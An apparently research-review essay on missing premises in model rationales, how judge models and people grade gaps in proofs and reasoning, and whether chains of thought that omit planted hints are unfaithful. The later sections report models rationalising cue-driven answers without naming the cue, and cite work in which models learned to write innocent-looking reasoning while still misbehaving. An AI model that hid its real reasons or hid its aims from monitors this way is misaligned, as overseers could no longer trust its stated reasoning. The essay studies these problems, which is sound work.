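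The models still answered solvable problems after the new training instead of refusing everything. On ordinary school maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.50% after the new training and 93.85% after training on solvable problems only. In smaller runs, its score on the same problems fell from 92.49% to 82.10% when the share of training problems lacking a premise rose from a tenth to a half.

A model that invents a premise may still be able to tell that one is missing. The version of Qwen3-8B trained only on solvable problems scored 8.84 on another set of unanswerable maths problems, but it was marked correct on 74.11% of them when the prompt invited it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. On the 274 problems, a different prompt that encouraged the model to express uncertainty raised its score only from 8.66 to 9.58.

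### What strictness costs

The most obvious drawback is length. *LogicGraph* can require complete citations because each puzzle has a few dozen facts and rules at most. In mathematics, full detail takes far more space. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* discusses Jeremy Avigad's account of how mathematicians write rigorous informal proofs despite the "prodigious" length involved. Even the parcel sentence would need premises about strikes, bank holidays and floods before "will arrive by Thursday" strictly followed. A customer who has to read all of these may miss the delivery time, the one premise worth checking.

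Requiring every premise to be stated also rejects good arguments. More than nine in ten of the arguments in Hitchcock's samples would fail, however sound their unstated rules. Adding "probably" to an argument doesn't solve this, because Prover9 tests only whether a conclusion must follow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles exclude the ambiguity and uncertainty of ordinary reasoning.

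*FATE* shows how much a very strict test can reject. Jiang and colleagues also required each proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The graders accepted DeepSeek-R1's ordinary-language proofs for 71 of the 100 problems in the easier of two new sets, but the model didn't produce a single valid Lean proof in 64 attempts per problem. In 70 of those 71 cases, its Lean version cited theorems that Lean's library doesn't contain or used real ones incorrectly. These failures reflect how well a 2025 model wrote Lean far more than whether its mathematics was sound.

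Defenders of the strict policy can reply that it was never meant for every rationale, and that the standard should depend on the rationale's purpose. This affects how to judge even the count of 297 elements. The prompt for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 asked for a plan of the proof, followed by the proof in Lean, and a plan can reasonably leave the hard part for later. But none of the models produced a valid Lean proof for any problem in the harder set, which includes this one, so no valid proof followed the plan.

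In the parcel example, whether the model should have to state the delivery time depends on who is reading and what they will do with the answer. A customer who already knows how long the post takes and only wants to plan his week loses nothing if the model leaves it out. A shop that promises refunds for late parcels has good reason to require both the delivery time and its source in every message, even if most customers never read them.

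## How model judges and human readers treat missing steps

Strict and charitable grading both assume that the grader can see what a rationale leaves out. A strict grader has to notice a missing step to penalize it, and a charitable one has to notice it to ask whether any premise would fill the gap. Researchers have tested this assumption by deleting steps from good reasoning and by comparing model judges' marks with those of experts.

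### Deleting a step from a finished solution

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small judge models worked solutions and asked them whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a necessary calculation, and some contained a plausible but invented supporting fact. The table shows how often each judge called a solution invalid. The last number in each judge's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets.

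| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step and flagged at most 3.3% of the intact ones. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is weak evidence because it answered "VALID" for 148 of 150 items. The result for the largest judge is more informative because it flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, which shows that it could reject a solution. Yet it flagged solutions with a deleted step hardly more often than intact ones.

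Madiraju had predicted the reverse, that judges would be more lenient towards invented support than towards gaps. The paper's explanation is that a judge can find an invented fact in the text, but can only spot a missing step by reconstructing the intended derivation and noticing what is absent.

A more innocent explanation is that the missing step is sometimes obvious. Suppose a problem says that Tom buys four boxes of six eggs and breaks three, and a solution reads "24 − 3 = 21, so he has 21 eggs left." The solution skips the multiplication, but readers can easily see that 24 is 4 × 6, and the answer follows. Hitchcock would also pass it. Madiraju accepts that passing such a solution is defensible, because the question was whether the answer follows, not whether every step is there.

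The pass rates therefore don't show whether a judge saw the gap and filled it or never noticed it. The same doubt applies to the *LogicGraph* judges that accepted a step without Rule 5. The largest model caught fewer deletions than the smallest, perhaps because it was less attentive or because it filled the gaps more easily. It also ran in a compressed form on different software, so size may not be the cause.

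According to Madiraju, adding solutions with known errors, such as wrong arithmetic, would help settle this by showing which judges approve everything. It would also help to tell the judges explicitly to check that every step is present.

### Premises a model can calculate with

In the study's other experiments, the same models answered questions instead of judging solutions. Madiraju added a premise to each word problem that the problem itself didn't support. Some premises supplied a number the model could use, and others were useless for calculation.

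One problem mentioned no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began with the premise that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without noting that the price appeared only in the question.

Across the four models, a usable premise made the response 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the question couldn't be answered, and 9 to 37 points more likely to commit to an answer. The drop in such warnings was smaller in the larger model of each family, but still present. Madiraju scored the responses by matching phrases and checked only 40 by hand, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Correcting a scoring flaw found during that check made the effect larger.

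In the parcel example, a customer might ask, "Given that standard post takes two days, when will my parcel arrive?" A model that behaves like these would probably say Wednesday. This isn't obviously a mistake, since the instructions never told the models to reject premises in the question, and people normally go along with what the other person has just said. The customer also gets the answer to the question he asked. Accepting the premise is riskier when the two-day figure comes from a web page or another model's output, because nobody has chosen to assume it.

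Some behaviour is harder to excuse in this way. On questions about a reading passage, models sometimes claimed that the passage stated the invented premise. In a test of Gemma-4-E2B, Madiraju also interrupted a chain of thought and either deleted one intermediate value or changed it to a wrong one. The model still reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time after a late deletion, but only 34.5% of the time after a late alteration. When the change came early, the figures were 41.6% for deletions and 18.6% for alterations. The model flagged only 34% of the altered values, though it could have checked them against the problem.

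A missing number did this model less harm than a wrong one, while the largest judge caught invented facts more often than missing steps. This may be because a model solving a problem has to work out the missing number before it can continue, whereas a judge already has a finished answer and can reach a verdict without filling anything in. But the two results come from different tasks and different models, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

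### Why graders err in both directions

Tests of small judges on school arithmetic are limited. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven larger judge models with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 model-written proofs from university mathematics. The experts scored each proof from 0 to 1. A proof that failed to explain a minor point could get 0.9, while one with a small but real error got 0.75. The researchers counted 0.9 or more as a pass, so a proof could pass despite a harmless omission.

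The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three-quarters of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts most closely across the widest range of subjects, still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed. These proofs had many kinds of faults, so the figures measure leniency in general, not just failure to notice missing steps.

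DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' 67.7%, but it still made many errors. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. Out of 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677, while DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly pass 128 and wrongly fail 83. It would pass 722 in total, only 45 more than the experts, despite getting 211 wrong. A team that checked only how often its judge model approved rationales could miss such errors.

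The direction of the errors depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were about 0.15 below the experts'. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, these scores were lower because the models penalise valid proofs for leaving out steps in standard calculations, while experts accept such omissions.

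*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compares experts' and models' marks, from 0 to 7, for 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, OpenAI's o3 over-scored weak proofs (0 to 2 marks) by 1.7 points on average. It gave strong proofs (5 to 7 marks) 0.8 points less than it did when it had both documents. In one case, without the documents, o3 called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. When it had them, it gave the same proof 1, pointing out that an inequality the proof relied on could fail.

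Part of the reason o3 over-scored proofs seems to be that it often couldn't solve the problems itself. On problems where its own proofs scored 2 or less, it over-scored other proofs by 1.4 points on average. A grader that can't solve a problem can't easily tell how much of a proof is missing.

Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median mark from five runs of o3 with both documents. It still marked 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. To find out why, they read 50 proofs that it had badly misgraded. In one, the whole argument depended on the false claim that a certain expression is never negative. The grader treated the claim as needing more justification and gave partial credit.

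Other proofs lost marks for leaving out something trivial, particularly in geometry, where each step often depends on the one before. If a proof left a routine equality of two angles implicit, the grader could treat the steps that relied on it as unproven too. At other times, the grader overlooked a geometrical step that was wrong.

Both sorts of mistake are possible because a grader who notices a gap must also judge how much work it would take to fill and whether anything true would fill it. One *QEDBench* rubric shows how much this judgment can affect a score. The problem asks for a proof that a network contains a route whose first stop lies in one given set of points, its second stop in another, and so on. The usual proof shows that at least half of the network's points are reachable at each stage, then chooses the last stop and works backwards. A proof that leaves out the working backwards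 can still get 0.9, because that step follows at once from the definition of the reachable points. A proof that picks the stops one at a time, without showing that a suitable next stop always exists, is missing the idea that makes the theorem true and gets 0.5.

### What human readers notice

People also miss gaps more easily than other faults. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 people online to read a model's moral judgement of a situation shown in a picture and a short text. Each person saw one situation, one chain of reasoning and one verdict. The researchers prepared the reasoning as follows:

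1. GPT-4V wrote a chain for each situation, with instructions not to skip any critical step. GPT-5.2 and two human annotators checked that it was free of errors.
2. A judge model identified the sentences on which the verdict most depended.
3. For an omission, the researchers deleted one of these sentences and smoothed over the join. For a contradiction, they reversed a sentence's main claim so that it clashed with an earlier one. For an invented fact, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supported.
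4. The judge model checked that the chain now contained the intended error and no other. Two annotators checked a sample of 120 and confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of them.

Participants then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The table shows the results, with agreement and trust rated from 1 to 7.

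| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented fact | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was error-free, 15.5% of participants still reported an error. Deleting a sentence raised that rate by 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction and 51 for an invented fact. Participants also lost much less trust in the system after a deletion than after either of the other two errors.

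The wording of the question may explain some of this. A missing premise isn't a factual error, and someone who thinks the verdict is right may not call it a logical error either. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the deleted step too obvious to mention. As with the judge models, a "no" could come from a reader who supplied the missing step or from one who didn't notice it was missing.

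People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong according to its source dataset, but they were no better at recognising omissions. When the verdict was correct, 31% reported an error in reasoning with an omission and 4% in clean reasoning, a difference of 27 points. When it was incorrect, the figures were 48% and 27%, a difference of 21 points. Many people who disliked the conclusion seem to have blamed the reasoning whether or not anything was missing.

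Omissions were also the most likely to leave a reader relying on faulty reasoning. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, the participant missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented facts. (Another table in the paper gives a higher rate for omissions, 35% to 42%.) The difference seems to arise mainly because readers overlook omissions more often. About 61% of participants missed the omission, compared with about a third for the other errors. Participants who missed an omission gave high ratings about as often as those who missed a contradiction (45% and 47%), and the share for invented facts was 39%.

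Participants reported errors less often when the wording was confident, in 40.5% of chains with words such as "definitely" compared with 50.4% of chains with hedging words such as "might". These averages appear to include chains without errors, so some of the difference may come from fewer false alarms, but Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions. A customer may therefore be less likely to question "It left on Monday by standard post, so it will definitely arrive by Thursday" than the same sentence with "probably".

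Some readers notice gaps unprompted. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and one complained that some steps "make abrupt jumps" from earlier statements. Their tool, ReasonDiag, diagrams which steps depend on which and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from its premises. Based on interviews with 16 participants, they report that the tool helped people find erroneous steps and their causes. This is encouraging, but it concerns errors in general, not missing steps in particular. The tool also relies on a language model to decide which earlier statements are a step's premises, so it may connect a step to a premise that the rationale's author never used.

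### What helps a grader see a gap

Graders improve most clearly when they have more to compare the proof with. Ma and colleagues tested models with and without a reference solution (a correct proof of the same problem) and a marking scheme (a list of what earns or loses marks). The table shows the average difference between the models' marks and the experts' marks, in points out of 7.

| Materials | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
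|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution for all three models. This makes sense for proofs with gaps, because a reference solution shows one complete route but not which parts an author may leave out, which a marking scheme can specify in advance. One scheme deducts a single point from a proof that doesn't use the fact that two numbers differ, but allows at most 3 points out of 7 if the proof stops after its first main idea.

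Some of the benefit arises because the experts had used the same marking schemes, so a model that followed them was bound to agree with the experts more often. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a newly generated scheme, its average error was 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme. The error was 1.33 with the reference solution alone, so the new schemes gave less than half the improvement that the original scheme did.

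Telling a grader to be strict had mixed results. Instructions to follow the marking scheme literally reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error from 1.34 to 1.23, because it had been marking too generously. They raised o3's average error from 0.96 to 1.10, because its marks had been right on average and became too low. Gonzalez and colleagues tried a stricter rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, and the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The comparison is a little unfair because the experts had used the more lenient rubric, but the scores themselves also changed little. The average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926.

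Asking directly about missing premises has a much larger effect. Park and colleagues gave the chains from their human study to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented facts. They also detected omissions inconsistently. In a separate check with five attempts per chain, only 42% of the omissions were caught in at least one attempt. The researchers then compared three prompts. The first was a generic question about whether there was a factual or logical error, the second defined the three types of error, and the third added an instruction to check for a missing premise that the verdict needed.

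| Prompt | Clean chains flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Definitions of the errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Told to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When given definitions of the errors, the judge caught far more omissions without raising more false alarms. So its low detection rates under the generic question don't mean that it couldn't detect them. When told to look for a missing premise, it caught a few more but also objected to half of the clean chains.

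How much this matters depends on how common harmful gaps are. Suppose 100 of a shop's 1,000 rationales omit something essential, and these rates hold. The prompt with definitions would catch 79 of the 100 and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. The prompt about missing premises would catch 90 and wrongly flag 450. The shop would have to read 270 more sound rationales to find 11 more bad ones. Some of those false alarms may be defensible, since few arguments include everything they depend on.

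False alarms also make it hard to tell how often models leave out essential steps. Park and colleagues conclude that omissions are the most common error in unedited model-written reasoning. But their judge flags about 20% of clean chains, and in one check it flagged an error of some kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains, so most of those could have been false alarms. However, two human annotators agreed with 92% of the judge's labels in a sample of model-written chains.

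Instructions to do more checking can also make a model less accurate. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, to ask about or to reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so the result may not hold for others.

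Madiraju didn't ask the judges whether every step was present, and Park and colleagues asked models, but not people, about missing premises. The improvement from marking schemes is in overall marks, so we don't know how much came from better treatment of gaps. None of these studies asked judges to write out each missing statement and say where a reader would get it.

The most useful test would pair two versions of the same rationale, one omitting a step that any competent reader could supply and the other omitting a step that needs proof or is false. A good judge should pass the first and fail the second. Park and colleagues suggest a similar approach for human readers, with separate tests for missing inferences and for information that everyone takes for granted.

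## Whether leaving out a decisive influence makes a chain of thought unfaithful

A judge that finds every missing premise can still overlook what decided the answer. Even if the shop's model had written out the three-day limit, it might have chosen Thursday because the customer named that day.

Hint tests plant an influence in the prompt so that researchers know what to look for. Researchers mostly agree that chains of thought often leave this influence out, but they disagree about whether the omission makes a chain of thought unfaithful or only incomplete.

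### How a hint test works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the cue.

In the parcel example, a researcher could first leave out when the customer expects delivery, and the model might answer "By Friday". If she then added "I'm expecting it on Thursday", the model might write, "It left on Monday by standard post, so it will arrive by Thursday." The customer's expectation would have changed the answer, but the rationale wouldn't mention it.

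Because of the third step, the result applies only to answers that the cue changed. If a model leaves out the cue in 75% of those cases, it doesn't follow that 75% of its ordinary rationales leave out a decisive influence.

Turpin and others used an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, but their chains of thought never gave the pattern as a reason. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

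In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others planted the answer more openly, for example by writing "the answer is C" in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. They also cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, only 7%. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 presumably differ because the experiments used different hints, so a model's omission rate depends partly on the hints used to measure it.

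Merely mentioning the cue is not enough to pass. A model could work out Thursday from the timetable and then add that this matches what the customer expected. It could also learn to blame the customer's message for every answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, deal with this by testing in both directions. A second model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the answer would have been without the cue. Their score combines the share of influenced answers that this reader detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

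score = √(share detected × share cleared)

The score would be 0 if a model attributed every answer to the cue and the reader believed it, since the reader would never rule out the cue's influence, or if the model gave no sign of that influence, since the reader would never detect it. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on such tests until Hase and Potts trained them for it.

### Why an omission can undermine the explanation

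Completeness is one of four conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful chain of thought, and a chain that leaves out a decisive hint usually fails others too. Their example is the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A normal chain finds that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning that line.

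This chain is incomplete because it leaves out the hint. It also fails the condition of *causal dependence*, since the answer came from the hint and not from the reasoning in the chain. *Causal relevance* applies to single steps, and a step is irrelevant if the model gives the same answer after someone replaces it with its negation. The chain also fails the last condition, *soundness*, because the sum is wrong, but a chain would still be sound if the hint happened to fit a valid argument.

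Barez and colleagues treat some failures as more serious than others. The table lists their three kinds of failure, the conditions each one breaks, and what they think a reader can still use.

| Failure | Conditions broken | How to detect it | What the chain is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias-driven rationalisation:* a cue decides the answer and the chain argues for it | Causal dependence, causal relevance, completeness | Add or change a cue | It is "actively misleading" about how the model decided |
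| *Silent error correction:* a written step is wrong, but the model goes on as if it were right | Causal relevance, completeness, soundness | Read the steps for inconsistencies | Partly useful, since the answer is correct but the route may not be |
| *Latent shortcut:* the model gets the answer by a route it doesn't write down, such as a memorised pattern | Completeness | Look inside the model | Useful if someone validates it, since it is "lossy, not false" |

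The last row supports much of the case for defending incomplete chains. If the shop's model used a three-day limit without writing it down, its rationale was incomplete, but the dispatch date and the type of post did help produce the answer. If the model copied Thursday from the customer, the rationale belongs in the first row. Changing the prompt could expose the copying, but according to the table, finding an unwritten shortcut requires access to the model's internal activity.

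The description "lossy, not false" doesn't fit everything that Barez and colleagues put in that row. They include a finding from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and others, 2025) that models working on hard competition problems occasionally made nonsensical simplifications or leaps and still reached the correct answer, without acknowledging that anything was wrong. This evidence matters because nobody had planted a hint. When a model leaps over valid steps, it leaves out true statements that a reader might supply. But a nonsensical simplification is a false statement, and no added premise could make it a reason for the answer. A reader who finds one should treat the chain as false at that point, even if the final answer is right.

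In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie asked how often a reader could notice such an omission by reading the text. They gave six models questions on science, arithmetic and general facts, once unchanged and once with the correct answer added as the user's guess. For each model, they took 30 cases where the answer was wrong without the guess and right with it. Richards read all 180 chains of thought and judged whether each one acknowledged the guess and, if not, whether its reasoning was valid.

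Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the chains left out the guess, and 36% to 59% of those were still logically correct. These percentages work out to 173 of 180 chains leaving out the guess, with 87 of the 173 containing a valid argument. A careful reader would therefore have found nothing wrong with the logic in about half of the omissions. In the parcel example, such a chain would be a good argument for Thursday that the model may not have used.

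The evidence has several weaknesses. One person made all the judgements, and the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Richards and colleagues say that the experiment shows that such chains exist, not how common they are when nobody plants a guess. Without the guess, every model also scored below the 50% expected from tossing a coin on the yes-or-no questions, and one scored only 10%. Some of the initial "errors" may therefore have been answers in the wrong format rather than wrong conclusions, and adding a guess may have fixed the format.

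Richards and colleagues also call the valid chains "non-causal", which their experiment doesn't establish. They showed that the guess changed the answer, but they did not test whether it did so by changing the reasoning that led to the answer. A pupil who glimpses the right answer, for example, may go back, find her mistake and solve the problem properly. Her written solution leaves out the glimpse but still describes how she reached her final answer.

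Barez and colleagues worry about omissions largely because so many people rely on chains of thought as explanations. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. If a chain leaves out that a diagnosis depended on an irrelevant feature of the scan, a doctor who checks the stated reasons against a textbook won't find the problem.

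One objection is that people also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and we don't usually dismiss their explanations. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters we can check what people say against documents and other evidence. They also note that training can push a model to keep its aims out of its text, which doesn't normally happen to people. In work they cite by Baker and others, models penalised in training for suspicious chains of thought learned to write innocent-looking ones while still misbehaving. Finally, researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person, so it is reasonable to ask more of a model's explanations.

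### Why an omission may be compression

Barez and colleagues distrust chains of thought partly because a model computes in many components at once, which a sequence of sentences can't fully describe. But Zaman and Srivastava argue from the same fact that a missing hint may just be one of the things any readable account has to leave out. They also argue that researchers who use the hint test decide in advance which influence the model has to report.

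They first replicated the usual result by adding one of three hints to multiple-choice questions: a sentence giving a Stanford professor's view of the answer, metadata containing the answer, or black squares marking an option. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind changed answers left out the hint, and nearly all did when the hint was the metadata or the squares. In two larger models, the share that left it out was sometimes as low as 65%.

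They then applied two other measures to the chains that had failed. One, called Filler Tokens, replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget one written step at a time, and counts the chain as faithful if forgetting any single step changes the answer the model gives without a chain. By the first measure, more than 20% of the failed chains were faithful in many settings, with a maximum of 60% for the small models and 72% for the larger ones. By the second, the figure was at least 50% for one of the small models in every setting where it applied. The two measures also gave conflicting results. Google's Gemma 3 did relatively well on the first and badly on the second, while the Llama models showed the opposite pattern.

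This is good evidence that many chains which omit the hint do affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that the hint test is wrong about them, because the tests measure different things. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the three-dots test checks whether the answer depends on the chain, and the forgetting test checks whether any of its steps is relevant. Neither can detect that something important is missing. For example, a model that has read the customer's "Thursday" might write that standard post is usually quick and that Monday is a quiet day for the depot. If the model would have said "Friday" without those sentences, the chain passes the three-dots test, but the customer still doesn't learn that their "Thursday" led the model to give reasons to expect a quick delivery.

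The measures can also be wrong. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited chain may look unlike anything the model would write, and the model's answer can change for that reason alone. If a model has several routes to an answer, removing a step it used may not change that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's most interesting experiment measures how much of the hint's influence passes through the chain of thought. They use *causal mediation analysis*, which separates two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

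- The *direct effect* is the change when the prompt gains the hint but the chain stays as it was.
- The *indirect effect* is the change when the prompt stays as it was but the model receives the chain it wrote under the hint.

The following figures for the parcel are invented. With the plain prompt and the original chain, the model gives Thursday a probability of 20%. Adding the customer's day to the prompt while keeping the same chain raises this to 45%, so the direct effect is 25 percentage points. With the plain prompt and the chain the model wrote after reading the customer's day, the probability is 50%, so the indirect effect is 30 points. The hint's direct effect and its effect through the chain are about equal, although the chain never mentions the hint.

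For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three question sets, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, which states the answer, and the indirect effect was larger for the black squares. One larger model, Qwen-3-32B, was an exception, because its chains made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the metadata.

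So a chain of thought that omits a hint can still be one of the ways the hint changes the answer. This corrects the idea that models write such chains for show after they have decided, and it fits the example of the pupil who glimpsed the answer. But some of the chains state an answer before they end, and a model given such a chain can copy that answer. Part of the indirect effect may therefore come from copying rather than reasoning.

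The result is also compatible with a serious form of rationalisation. The hint may slant the chain of thought, which may then make the hinted answer more likely. In that case, the written reasons helped produce the answer but still mislead readers about what it depends on. If the customer had named Wednesday, the model might have written different reasons.

### What repeated sampling can show

Zaman and Srivastava also ask whether a model that leaves out the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They generate 128 responses to each question and keep those that give the hinted answer. Let *n* be the number they keep and *c* the number of those that mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* responses drawn from the *n* mentions it is

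faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* responses come from the *n* − *c* that don't mention the hint.

Suppose all 128 responses give the hinted answer and 8 of them mention the hint. The formula then gives:

| Number of responses drawn (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
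| Chance that at least one mentions the hint | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Zaman and Srivastava reason that if the model is compressing its reasoning, some further attempts will include the hint, but if it is unfaithful, none will. A curve that rises with *k* would then be a sign of incompleteness.

But the curve in the table rises because of arithmetic. For a single question, it rises whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. The curve would be the same for a model that always works from the hint but has room to mention it in only one response out of 16, and for a model that hides the hint but mentions it by accident in one out of 16.

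An average over many questions does provide some further information. Suppose there are 16 questions, with 128 responses to each. If 8 responses to every question mention the hint, the average follows the table. If all 128 responses to one question mention it and no others do, the average is also 0.06 for one response, but it stays at 0.06 however many responses one draws. A rising curve therefore shows that responses to the same question differ in whether they mention the hint. This means that the model can report the influence and often doesn't, but the curve doesn't show why.

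In the experiment, the curve rose steeply for only one of the three hints, the professor's opinion. With that hint, Gemma 3 reached nearly 0.9 at 16 responses, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, drawing more responses made little difference for any of the small models. Of the larger models, Qwen-3-32B improved somewhat with all three hints, but Llama 3.3 70B improved mainly with the professor's opinion. So by Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, most of the small models' omissions of the metadata and black squares look like real unfaithfulness.

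They see this contrast as support for their measure, arguing that if models were honest at random, the curves for the different hints would grow similarly and differ only in their starting rates. But a difference in starting rates alone can make one curve steep and another almost flat. Suppose that mentioning the hint is just as random as in the table but much rarer, so that for one question in ten, a single response out of 128 mentions the metadata, and for the other questions none do. The average is then about 0.001 for one response and only about 0.01 for 16.

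The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint is another source of doubt. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it caught only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. False alarms add up over repeated responses, so a judge that wrongly reported a mention in 2% of them would produce a value of about 0.28 at 16 responses for a model that never mentioned the hint. The nearly flat curves suggest that false alarms were rare for two of the hints, but they may have been more common for the professor's opinion, which a chain can mention without relying on it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two other measures on chains that contained no hint words, and those results held.

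It is also unclear whether lack of space explains the omissions. Drawing 16 responses gives the model more attempts without making each one longer, and "you said you expected it on Thursday" is a short sentence. Hase and Potts found that asking their models for more reasoning effort and describing the test to them each worked less well than training them to report the cue. Even if the rising curve does reflect compression, a customer gets only one response. If 8 in 128 responses mention that he expected it on Thursday, he has a 94% chance of receiving one that doesn't.

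### Skipped steps as a sign of unfaithfulness

Hint tests need a planted cue, so they can't show whether a particular chain of thought from ordinary use is faithful. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to judge this from the text. They collected over 1,000 chains that four models had written for questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps responsible. The most common sign of unfaithfulness, at about 24% of the total, was *step skipping*, where a chain jumps to its conclusion without essential intermediate reasoning.

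The instructions told annotators to judge whether the chain reflected the model's internal reasoning, and that errors in the reasoning did not matter. But they also listed gaps and missing steps as examples of unfaithfulness. A skipped step usually leaves a gap, so labeling gaps as unfaithful assumes an answer to the question in dispute. The annotators also had only the question, the chain and the answer, so they would have had to give the parcel sentence the same label whether the model had worked from the three-day limit or copied the customer's day. The label would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

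After the annotators had discussed the difficult cases and discarded those they couldn't settle, their agreement was between 81 and 97 on a scale where 100 is perfect. This shows that they applied the same standard, but it doesn't show that the standard tracks what happened inside the model. Shen and colleagues describe their signs as substitutes for the internal reasoning and leave checking them against the model's internal activity to later work.

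The same problem affects their comparison of methods for detecting unfaithful chains. A judge model that read the chain usually did best. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1, it had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.28 for a method that removes steps and checks whether the answer changes. But the judge's prompt described much the same signs that the annotators had looked for, including hidden steps, so its higher score doesn't show that judge models are better than experiments at detecting unfaithfulness. The method that removes steps tests whether the answer depends on the text, and it may have disagreed with the annotators because the annotators were wrong.

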